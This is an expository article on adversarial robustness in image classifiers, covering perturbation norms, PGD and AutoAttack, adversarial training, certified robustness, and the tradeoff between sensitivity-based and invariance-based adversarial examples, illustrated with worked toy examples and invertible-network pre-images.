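# The Tradeoff Between Invariance and Sensitivity in Adversarially Robust Classifiers

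## Adversarial examples and training for robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes too faint to see, which the classifier labels differently even though the picture still shows the same thing. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make classifiers robust, which in most of this work means keeping the answer the same whenever the input changes only a little.

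Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. People see a 5, but models trained to keep the same answer under changes of that size still answer 3. The altered digit is an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model's answer stays the same when the true label changes. A photograph with faint noise added is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if the noise changes the model's answer but not the true label. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the usual defences against sensitivity-based examples make models more vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

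### How a classifier decides

A neural-network classifier computes one score for each class and answers with the class whose score is largest. These scores are the logits. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$, the classifier is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x).$$

Suppose a digit classifier gives an image a logit of 4 for "3", 3 for "5" and 0 for "8", ignoring the other digits, so it predicts "3". The network turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss here is 0.33 if the image is a 3 and 1.33 if it is a 5.

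An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more per class. The decision boundary is where the two largest logits are equal. An attacker looks for a small change to the image that moves it across this boundary.

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in size. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* splits them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has more than 14 million photographs, though most work on classifiers uses a version with 1,000 classes.

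### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns a list of pixel changes into one number. For example, a four-pixel image might have brightness values of (0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Change A turns it into (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2), which changes two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4. Change B turns it into (0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.45), which changes all four pixels by 0.25.

| Norm | What it measures | Change A | Change B |
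|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | Number of pixels that differ | 2 | 4 |
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of the absolute differences | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest single difference | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Strictly speaking, $\ell_0$ is not a norm, but researchers treat it as one. The four measures can rank the same changes differently by size, so the choice among them matters. The edit that turned the 3 into a 5 was small in the $\ell_0$ sense because it altered only 20 pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

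The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm. On MNIST the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.3. All 784 pixels can change by up to this amount at once, so a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3 while a white stroke pixel falls from 1 to 0.7. On CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255. Each colour value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so it can change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large per pixel.

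Classifiers can be robust only to perturbations of limited size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can get right. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, but it had tested only a weak attack.

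### Where the budget came from, and what it assumes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, rather than fixing a limit on its size, such that $f(x+r)=l$ and every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, and in one set of examples it made a well-known ImageNet network label every altered picture an ostrich. They expected a good network to resist such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later in the paper they make the weaker claim that imperceptibly tiny changes do not *normally* alter the class.

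*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known argument for the fixed $\ell_\infty$ cap. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, which means a classifier has no reason to respond to smaller changes. This is a good argument, but it only covers changes below that precision. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, about 64 times larger, and defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink and that people read the perturbed digits without difficulty. People may well read the images that a particular attack produces, but it does not follow that they would give the original label to every image within 0.25 of the original.

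Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial robustness using a general set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, meant to capture perceptual similarity. They used the $\ell_\infty$ ball for $\mathcal{S}$ and noted that richer notions of similarity were a direction for future research.

All of this rests on one assumption, which Tramèr and colleagues write out with the help of an oracle $\mathcal{O}$, the source of the true label for any input (in practice, a group of human labellers). The assumption is that every perturbation within the budget keeps the true label:

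$$\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x).$$

Adversarial training assumes that a perturbation within the chosen budget leaves an image's true label unchanged. Hardly anyone would dispute this for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, but it is false for an $\ell_0$ budget of 20 pixels on MNIST, where a 3 can be altered so that people see a different digit.

The standard measure of robustness builds the assumption in. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which some perturbation within the budget makes the model depart from the original label:

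$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,f(x+\Delta)\neq y \ \text{ for some } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, and an input counts as an error if any allowed Δ produces a label other than $y$. If a model misclassifies 5 of 100 unmodified test images, and an attacker could make it misclassify another 20, the robust error is 25% and the robust accuracy is 75%. The label $y$ is always that of the original image, so if Δ turns a 3 into a 5, the formula counts the answer "5" as an error and "3" as correct.

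### Finding a bad perturbation

Computing robust error exactly would require searching the whole ball around each input, which is infeasible for large networks, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction would increase the loss. It works because the small effects of these changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$.

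Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Hold the model's weights θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
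4. Project: return any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

With a budget of 0.3, a pixel that started at 0.2 can go as high as 0.5 and as low as 0, since brightness cannot be negative. If a step of 0.01 takes it from 0.495 to 0.505, the projection reduces it to 0.5. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and with 7 steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale on CIFAR-10.

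PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was too optimistic for evaluating other defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness results to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Dividing one CIFAR-10 model's logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work again, without changing any of the model's decisions.

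Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one is another gradient-based method, and one uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. It has since become the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it for its rankings.

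### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it reads:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. PGD then attacks the updated model on the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, if the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, the gradient at that maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. Neither condition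 quite holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original, without anyone checking that it still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on an even mixture of clean and perturbed digits, compared the procedure to requesting labels for new points, with the human replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Copying is harmless as long as the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. When it does, the model learns a wrong label.

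A strong attack matters in training too. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step perturbations at large budgets learned to resist those and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD could collapse into giving the same answer for every input. The explanation they offer is geometric: a simple boundary may separate the data points, but separating the whole box around each point takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network. (The picture takes for granted that each box lies entirely on its own side of the *true* boundary.)

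The method worked when the model had enough capacity. Their MNIST model scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran on it at a budget of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 87.3% and 45.8% at a budget of 8/255. Results have improved a lot since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a harder test than the one behind the 45.8%. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images, so robustness still lowers clean accuracy. The leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

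### What a certificate proves

A model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. Adversarial training cannot rule this out, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Certified robustness is a proof that the model's answer is constant within a stated distance of an input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ways to obtain such a proof. Exact verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete, so it does not scale. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

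Lipschitz networks give a deterministic guarantee from a single run of the model. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is the most that its logits can move per unit of change in the input. If the designer builds the network so that $L$ is known, then under the $\ell_2$ norm the answer cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{z_{\text{largest}} - z_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For the image with logits 4, 3 and 0, and $L=1$, the certified distance is about 0.71. Any network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but if the network is trained in the usual way, the easily computed upper bound on that constant is so large that the certified distance is close to zero.

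Certified results have also improved, though at small distances. The best CIFAR-10 model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) classifies 92.7% of test images correctly, and 81.7% are both correctly classified and certified at an $\ell_2$ distance of 36/255. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length about twelve times as great. On ImageNet, their largest model has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, also at an $\ell_2$ distance of 36/255.

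A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the true label at every point in the region, which no current method has. Certified accuracy, the figure that papers report, checks the label only at the centre. A model can therefore classify a 3 correctly and have a valid proof that it predicts 3 everywhere within the budget, even if that region includes an image that people read as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues found images of this kind within the certified distance of a published MNIST model.

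## Two opposite errors and the distance that confuses them

If a digit is changed from a 3 to a 5 and a model still answers 3, describing the mistake requires definitions that include both the true label and the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues give two such definitions. In both, $x$ is an input for which the classifier's answer $f(x)$ equals the true label $\mathcal{O}(x)$, and $x^*$ is an altered version of $x$ with $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$.

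- $x^*$ is a **sensitivity-based adversarial example** if $f(x^*)\neq f(x)$ while $\mathcal{O}(x^*)=\mathcal{O}(x)$.
- $x^*$ is an **invariance-based adversarial example** if $f(x^*)=f(x)$ while $\mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\bot$.

The symbol $\bot$ stands for "no valid label". It excludes the case where an attacker scribbles over a 3 until nobody can read it and the model still classifies it as a 3.

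Tramèr and colleagues leave the condition $\mathcal{O}(x^*)=\mathcal{O}(x)$ out of their formal definition of a sensitivity-based example and treat it as an assumption about the perturbation budget ε. If the assumption holds, invariance-based examples exist only at distances larger than ε, so the two kinds do not overlap. If it fails, a 3 that has been changed into a 5 satisfies the formal definition of a sensitivity-based example when the model correctly classifies it as a 5.

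Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and put no limit on the size of the change. They wanted to map everything that a network ignores, so they worked with pre-images. The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that a model, or one of its layers, maps to that output. Matching all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet model is hard, so a completely different picture that does so is informative however far it is from the original. Tramèr and colleagues require only the final label to match, which is easy, and they point out that without a bound the attack becomes trivial, because an attacker given an 8 could use any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8. A single test error of this kind would then serve as an adversarial example for every 8 in the dataset.

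The bound also separates the two kinds of error. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues observed that without a bound, both definitions pick out the same inputs. Suppose a model classifies an image of a 5 as a 3. The image is a sensitivity-based example if the starting point is another 5 that the model classifies correctly, and an invariance-based example if the starting point is a correctly classified 3. With a bound of ε, the name depends on which correctly classified images lie within ε of the misclassified one.

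### Which answers count as wrong

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare with $f(x^*)$, the model's answer after an attack. Prediction-change risk uses the model's earlier answer, $f(x)$. Corrupted-instance risk, which is the same as robust error, uses the original true label, $\mathcal{O}(x)$. Error-region risk uses the true label of the altered input, $\mathcal{O}(x^*)$. Each risk is the probability that a random input $x$ has some $x^*$ within the budget for which $f(x^*)$ differs from the value it is compared with.

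Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed another version in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. It counts an altered input only if its true label is unchanged and the model classified the original input correctly. The table applies all four versions to a 3 that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

| Altered image shows | Model answers | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Same label only |
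|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | error | error | error | error |
| 5 | 3 | no error | no error | error | no error |
| 5 | 5 | error | error | no error | no error |

The middle row is the invariance-based example, which only error-region risk counts as an error. In the bottom row the model is right, but the two most common measures penalise it. Suggala and colleagues propose a definition that removes this penalty but still does not count the invariance-based example.

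Diochnos and colleagues give the conditions under which their three definitions agree. If no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, corrupted-instance risk equals error-region risk. If the model is also right on every original input, prediction-change risk equals them too. Neither condition holds in general, and when the first fails, a classifier identical to the oracle can score badly. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give the extreme example of a parity function, which indicates whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the right answer, so with a budget of a single bit, a perfect parity classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers a budget that covers the whole input space. The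 classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk is then a constant function, while the one with the lowest error-region risk is the true labelling.

Diochnos and colleagues also measured how far apart the definitions can be for a learned rule. Their inputs were random strings of 100 bits. The true rule was a monotone conjunction, which labels a string positive only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes a bit whenever a positive example has a 0 there. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive. The 7,232 training strings almost always contained no positive examples, so the learned rule kept all 100 bits. It was still almost never wrong on new strings, because nearly all strings are negative under both rules.

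An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to defeat this rule under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, since about half of its 100 bits are 0 and all of those zeros must become 1. About 10 flips are enough under the error-region definition, because turning the zeros on the true list into ones changes the right answer to "true" while the learned rule still outputs "false". This is an invariance-based error, and a measure that doesn't account for the new true label overstates the rule's robustness fivefold.

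Researchers still use corrupted-instance risk because it requires only the label that comes with the dataset, whereas error-region risk requires the true label at every point an attacker might reach. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, sets out the same three definitions and works mainly with corrupted-instance risk and prediction change. Liu also warns that papers often confuse the definitions and so make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

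### The smallest change that matters

Whether the definitions agree depends on how far an input is from the nearest input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call this distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the label-changing distance. For an input with label $y$,

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

For the 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change, $\varepsilon^*$ is at most 20 in the $\ell_0$ sense.

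A budget would separate harmless changes from harmful ones if the harmless ones were always smaller. Tramèr and colleagues make this into a definition. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input $x$, every $x_1$ with the same label as $x$ and every $x_2$ with a different label,

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1) < \text{dist}(x,x_2).$$

Distance-oracle misalignment occurs when, for some input, an input with a different label is at least as close as one with the same label. The usual norms are clearly misaligned for photographs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 240/255, nearly the full brightness range. Noise, motion blur and a change of saturation leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth alteration turns the picture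 into something else.

Take an input $x$ at which the distance is misaligned. Let $x_2$ be the nearest input with a different label, at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and let $x_1$ be an input with the same label as $x$ but farther away than $x_2$.

If the budget exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball around $x$ contains $x_2$. A model that gives one answer throughout the ball gives $x_2$ the label of $x$, which is wrong. This follows from the definitions, so no architecture or amount of data can avoid it. The error occurs even without misalignment.

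*If the budget is smaller than* $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model can be constant over the ball and correct everywhere in it. The ball leaves out $x_1$, so robust training says nothing about $x_1$ and the model may get it wrong, which would be a sensitivity-based error. It may also get it right. (At exactly $\varepsilon^*(x)$ the input $x_2$ sits on the edge of the ball, so constancy already forces the mistake.)

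Too large a budget therefore makes an invariance-based error certain, whereas a small one only leaves sensitivity-based errors possible. More data, a better architecture, or training on other kinds of harmless changes might still prevent those. Tramèr and colleagues write that low robust error "cannot prevent both" kinds of example. This is right if it means that no budget guarantees the absence of both. It doesn't mean that every classifier must make one error or the other, since the oracle, treated as a classifier, makes neither at any distance.

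Muthukumar and colleagues make the same argument about their picture of a rose hip. A budget large enough to include the noise also includes the alteration that changes the label, so a stable model must misclassify the altered picture. They call shrinking the budget "futile" because the smaller budget excludes the noise. That seems too strong. A smaller budget gives no guarantee about the noisy picture, but it doesn't force any model to misclassify it.

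Suggala and colleagues found the same threshold for accuracy. A Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest error rate the data allow. They proved that training with the standard adversarial risk still yields such a classifier if there is a Bayes-optimal rule whose answer doesn't change within ε of almost every data point. Otherwise, putting enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy. They tested this on two squares of points whose facing edges were 2 apart, with 30% of the labels flipped. The error stayed at the minimum of 30% for ε up to 1, half the gap, and could rise for larger ε. But a Bayes-optimal classifier can still disagree with the oracle in an empty gap, because moving the boundary where there are no data doesn't affect accuracy.

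### An example with two numbers

Each input is a pair $(s,n)$. The oracle labels it positive if $s > 0$ and negative if $s < 0$, and ignores $n$. Half the data are positive examples at $(0.3, 0)$ and half are negative examples at $(-0.9, 0)$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the label-changing distance is 0.3 for the positive examples and 0.9 for the negative ones. We consider three classifiers.

- The *shifted* classifier answers "positive" when $s$ is above −0.3, which is halfway between the two groups of data.
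- The *perfect* classifier answers "positive" when $s$ is above 0.
- The *flipping* classifier agrees with the perfect one until $n$ has moved 0.9 away from 0 in either direction, and from there on gives the opposite answer.

| Classifier | Robust error, ε = 0.2 | Robust error, ε = 0.4 | Error-region risk, ε = 0.4 | Error-region risk, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
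| Perfect | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flipping | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can move a positive example to any $s$ between −0.1 and 0.7, and a negative example to any $s$ between −1.3 and −0.5. The shifted classifier labels the first range positive and the second negative, so its robust error is zero. Yet it mislabels the point $(-0.1, 0)$, whose oracle label is negative. The perfect classifier labels that point correctly, but robust error counts this as a mistake on every positive example, which is half the data. Choosing the classifier with the lower robust error at 0.4 would therefore mean choosing the shifted classifier over the perfect one.

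The definition that Suggala and colleagues propose gives all three classifiers a risk of zero at this budget. It no longer penalizes the perfect classifier, but it does not detect the shifted one's error. The point $(-0.1, 0)$ also illustrates the change of starting point described in 2018. It is an invariance-based example when starting from the positive examples, which are 0.4 away, and would be a sensitivity-based example when starting from the negative ones, which are 0.8 away, if the budget were that large.

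A budget of 0.2 is safe for both groups, and all three classifiers have zero robust error at that budget. But the flipping classifier wrongly classifies $(0.3, 0.9)$ as negative, even though this point differs from a training example only in the irrelevant number. The perfect classifier doesn't make this mistake, so the small budget allows the mistake without causing it.

Raising the budget to 0.9 would bring the flip within reach of the attack, but the boxes around the positive and negative examples would then overlap for $s$ between −0.6 and 0. In that overlap, a robust classifier would have to give both answers at once, so no classifier could have zero robust error.

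Giving each group its own budget in the objective, just under 0.3 for the positive examples and just under 0.9 for the negative ones, would rule out the shifted classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) reports that some pairs of digit classes are easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius for all the data may be hard to set. Measuring distance by the change in $s$ alone would rule out the flipping classifier, because changes in $n$ would not count. Both changes to the objective require knowledge of the task that the norm doesn't contain.

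### How hard it is to build an aligned distance

Tramèr and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of this kind would amount to solving the task. Their Lemma 4 states that constructing a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, and the proof shows how to build each from the other.

An aligned distance can be used to build a classifier that labels every input correctly. The classifier stores one correctly labelled example from each class and gives a new input $x$ the label of the nearest example. If the true label of $x$ is $y$, only the example from class $y$ shares its label, so by alignment that example is strictly the nearest and the classifier returns $y$.

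*From a classifier to a distance.* Suppose $f(x)=\mathcal{O}(x)$ for every $x$. Let the distance between two inputs be 0 if $f$ gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Because $f$ is always right, every input that shares the true label of $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different true label, so the distance is aligned.

The lemma is correct, but its proof is short because the definition of an aligned distance is so strong. Every 3 that anyone could write, in any handwriting and at any slant, must be closer to a given 3 than any 5 is. With such a distance, one labelled example per class is enough to classify every input. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that we cannot hope to have such a distance in general, which seems right.

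A defender can use a misaligned distance if it and the budget, which may vary by input, together include the harmless changes an attacker is likely to use and exclude the harmful ones. In the example with two numbers, measuring only the change in $s$ discards exactly the irrelevant part of the input, but the resulting distance is still misaligned. From $(0.3, 0)$, the negative point $(-0.1, 0)$ is 0.4 away, closer than the positive point $(5, 0)$, which is 4.7 away. This misalignment is harmless because no defender needs a budget that reaches $s = 5$. The lemma doesn't establish how hard it is to find a suitable distance and budget.

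Misalignment also does not prevent a classifier from being right. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues devised a test case in which the data lie on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that a nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere, because its points are generally closer to inner points than to each other. In high dimensions, two random outer points are about 1.84 apart, while a random outer point is about 1.64 from a random inner one, so Euclidean distance is misaligned for typical pairs as well as contrived ones. Yet a classifier that compares the length of $x$ with 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 changes its answer.

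Muthukumar and colleagues attempt this more modest goal with a threat function that replaces the norm. For each direction in which the true label eventually changes, the function measures how far a perturbation goes in that direction as a fraction of the distance to the class boundary. The exact version requires the true labelling, as the lemma suggests it would. The practical version instead uses the directions from an input towards training examples of other classes. On ImageNet, it was competitive with DreamSim, a learned distance that its developers had tuned on human judgements of similarity, at separating harmless from harmful changes. A distance built from an imperfect model can inherit that model's mistakes, and Muthukumar and colleagues add that learned perceptual distances are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack.

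### Fixing one error without the other

A constant classifier is the simplest model that has one fault and not the other. Jacobsen and colleagues used one in 2019 to show the limits of stability alone. A model that answers "3" to everything cannot change its answer under any perturbation, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples. But its pre-image for "3" is the entire input space, so an attacker can turn a 3 into any other digit without changing the output. The rule that FIND-S learned comes close to this, since it answers "false" to practically every string. Accuracy reveals the fault on digits, where a constant classifier is usually wrong, but not on tasks where one answer is nearly always right. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness should involve at least accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

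For linear models, singular values describe both sensitivity and invariance. A matrix $A$ turns a change $\Delta$ in the input into a change $A\Delta$ in the output. Its largest singular value is the most it can stretch any change, and governs the model's sensitivity. Its smallest singular value is the least it stretches any change, and its null space contains the changes it erases. The smallest singular value and the null space govern invariance. In a general matrix, the largest and smallest singular values are independent of each other.

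Suppose that $A$ multiplies $s$ by 0.1 and $n$ by 10. The model is then too sensitive to the irrelevant number $n$ and barely responds to the relevant number $s$, so it has both faults. Dividing the whole matrix by 10 makes the model less sensitive to $n$, but also even less sensitive to $s$. Reducing only the factor on $n$ removes the excess sensitivity without changing the sensitivity to $s$. In this example, whether robustness increases invariance to things that matter depends on which directions the training suppresses, and a penalty on the largest singular value doesn't determine that.

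Jacobsen and colleagues then tested a classifier on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier used only the first 490 coordinates of each point. It computed the length of this visible part and compared it with a threshold $b$, set halfway between the largest such length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones. The ten hidden coordinates normally hold about 2% of a point's squared length, so the visible part has length 0.99 for a typical inner point and 1.29 for a typical outer point, and $b$ is somewhere near 1.13. Accuracy on test data was close to 100%.

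The sensitivity-based attack starts from a point on the outer sphere.

1. Shrink the visible coordinates until their length falls below $b$.
2. Stretch the hidden coordinates until the total length is 1.3 again.

The point is still on the outer sphere, but the model now assigns it to the inner one. For a typical point this takes an $\ell_2$ change of about 0.5.

The invariance-based attack starts from a point on the inner sphere.

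1. Leave the visible coordinates alone.
2. Stretch the hidden coordinates until the total length is 1.3.

The true label has changed from inner to outer, but the model's answer cannot change because the visible part of the input is the same. This takes an $\ell_2$ change of about 0.7. The nearest outer point is only 0.3 away, directly outwards from the centre, but the model labels it correctly because moving outwards also lengthens the visible part.

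Each attack works from only one of the two spheres. A point that stays on the inner sphere has a visible length of at most 1, so it never reaches the threshold. Changing the hidden coordinates of an outer point cannot move it onto the inner sphere if its visible part is longer than 1. Both attacks end at outer points with unusually large hidden coordinates, and random sampling almost never produces such points.

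The experiment shows how much a one-sided test can miss. An evaluator who applied only the sensitivity-based attack, and only to points on the inner sphere, would find no errors at any budget. The experiment doesn't show that robust training causes excessive invariance, because this classifier wasn't trained to be robust.

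## Different images that a network cannot tell apart

The spheres classifier ignored ten coordinates because its designers left them out. A network trained on photographs ignores far more information, without anyone having chosen what to leave out. One way to find out what it ignores is to look for pairs of images that people see as different and the network treats as the same.

### How layers lose information

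Many layers in a neural network give the same output for different inputs. The ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero, so −2 and −5 both become 0. Subsampling layers keep some values in a grid and drop the rest. If the layers form a single chain, two images with identical activations at one layer also have identical activations at every later layer.

The output is also much smaller than the input. An ImageNet classifier usually takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 numbers, and returns 1,000 logits. Holding the logits fixed generally leaves more than 149,000 independent directions in which the image can change.

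Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) define pre-images at three points in the network. Let $F_i(x)$ be the activations at layer $i$, $F(x)$ the logits and $f(x)$ the answer.

- The layer pre-image of $x$ contains every $x^*$ with $F_i(x^*)=F_i(x)$.
- The logit pre-image contains every $x^*$ with $F(x^*)=F(x)$.
- The answer pre-image contains every $x^*$ with $f(x^*)=f(x)$.

Each set contains the one above it. Images with matching activations have matching logits, and images with matching logits get the same answer. The reverse is not true, since logits of (4, 3, 0) and (9, 1, 2) give the same answer.

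A large pre-image is not a fault in itself, since a digit classifier should give the same output for a 3 and for the same 3 shifted by one pixel. The model is over-invariant if the pre-image also contains images with a different true label.

### A network that can run backwards

Computing a pre-image is intractable for most networks, so Jacobsen and colleagues built one, the fully invertible RevNet, for which it takes a single step. Its layers lose no information. A typical layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $(a+g(b),\,b)$, where $g$ can be any function, even a non-invertible one. Subtracting $g(b)$ recovers $a$.

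The network's output therefore has as many numbers as its input. The classifier uses one number per class as the logits, written $z_s$, and ignores the rest, written $z_n$. It discards information only at this last step. The design sacrificed little accuracy by the standards of the time. On ImageNet the network's error was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, three widely used classifiers.

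Jacobsen and colleagues call their attack metameric sampling. It needs two images, A and B.

1. Run A through the network and keep its logits, $z_s$.
2. Run B through the network and keep its unused variables, $\tilde z_n$.
3. Put the two together and run the network backwards: $x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$.

The result is a metamer of A, meaning that it has exactly the same logits as A, even if it looks different. For example, suppose a single layer maps $(a,b)$ to $(a+b^2,\,b)$, with the first output as the logit. It maps input A, $(3,1)$, to $(4,1)$ and input B, $(1,2)$, to $(5,2)$. Combining A's logit with B's unused variable gives $(4,2)$, and inverting the layer gives $(0,2)$. This input has A's logit but is much closer to B.

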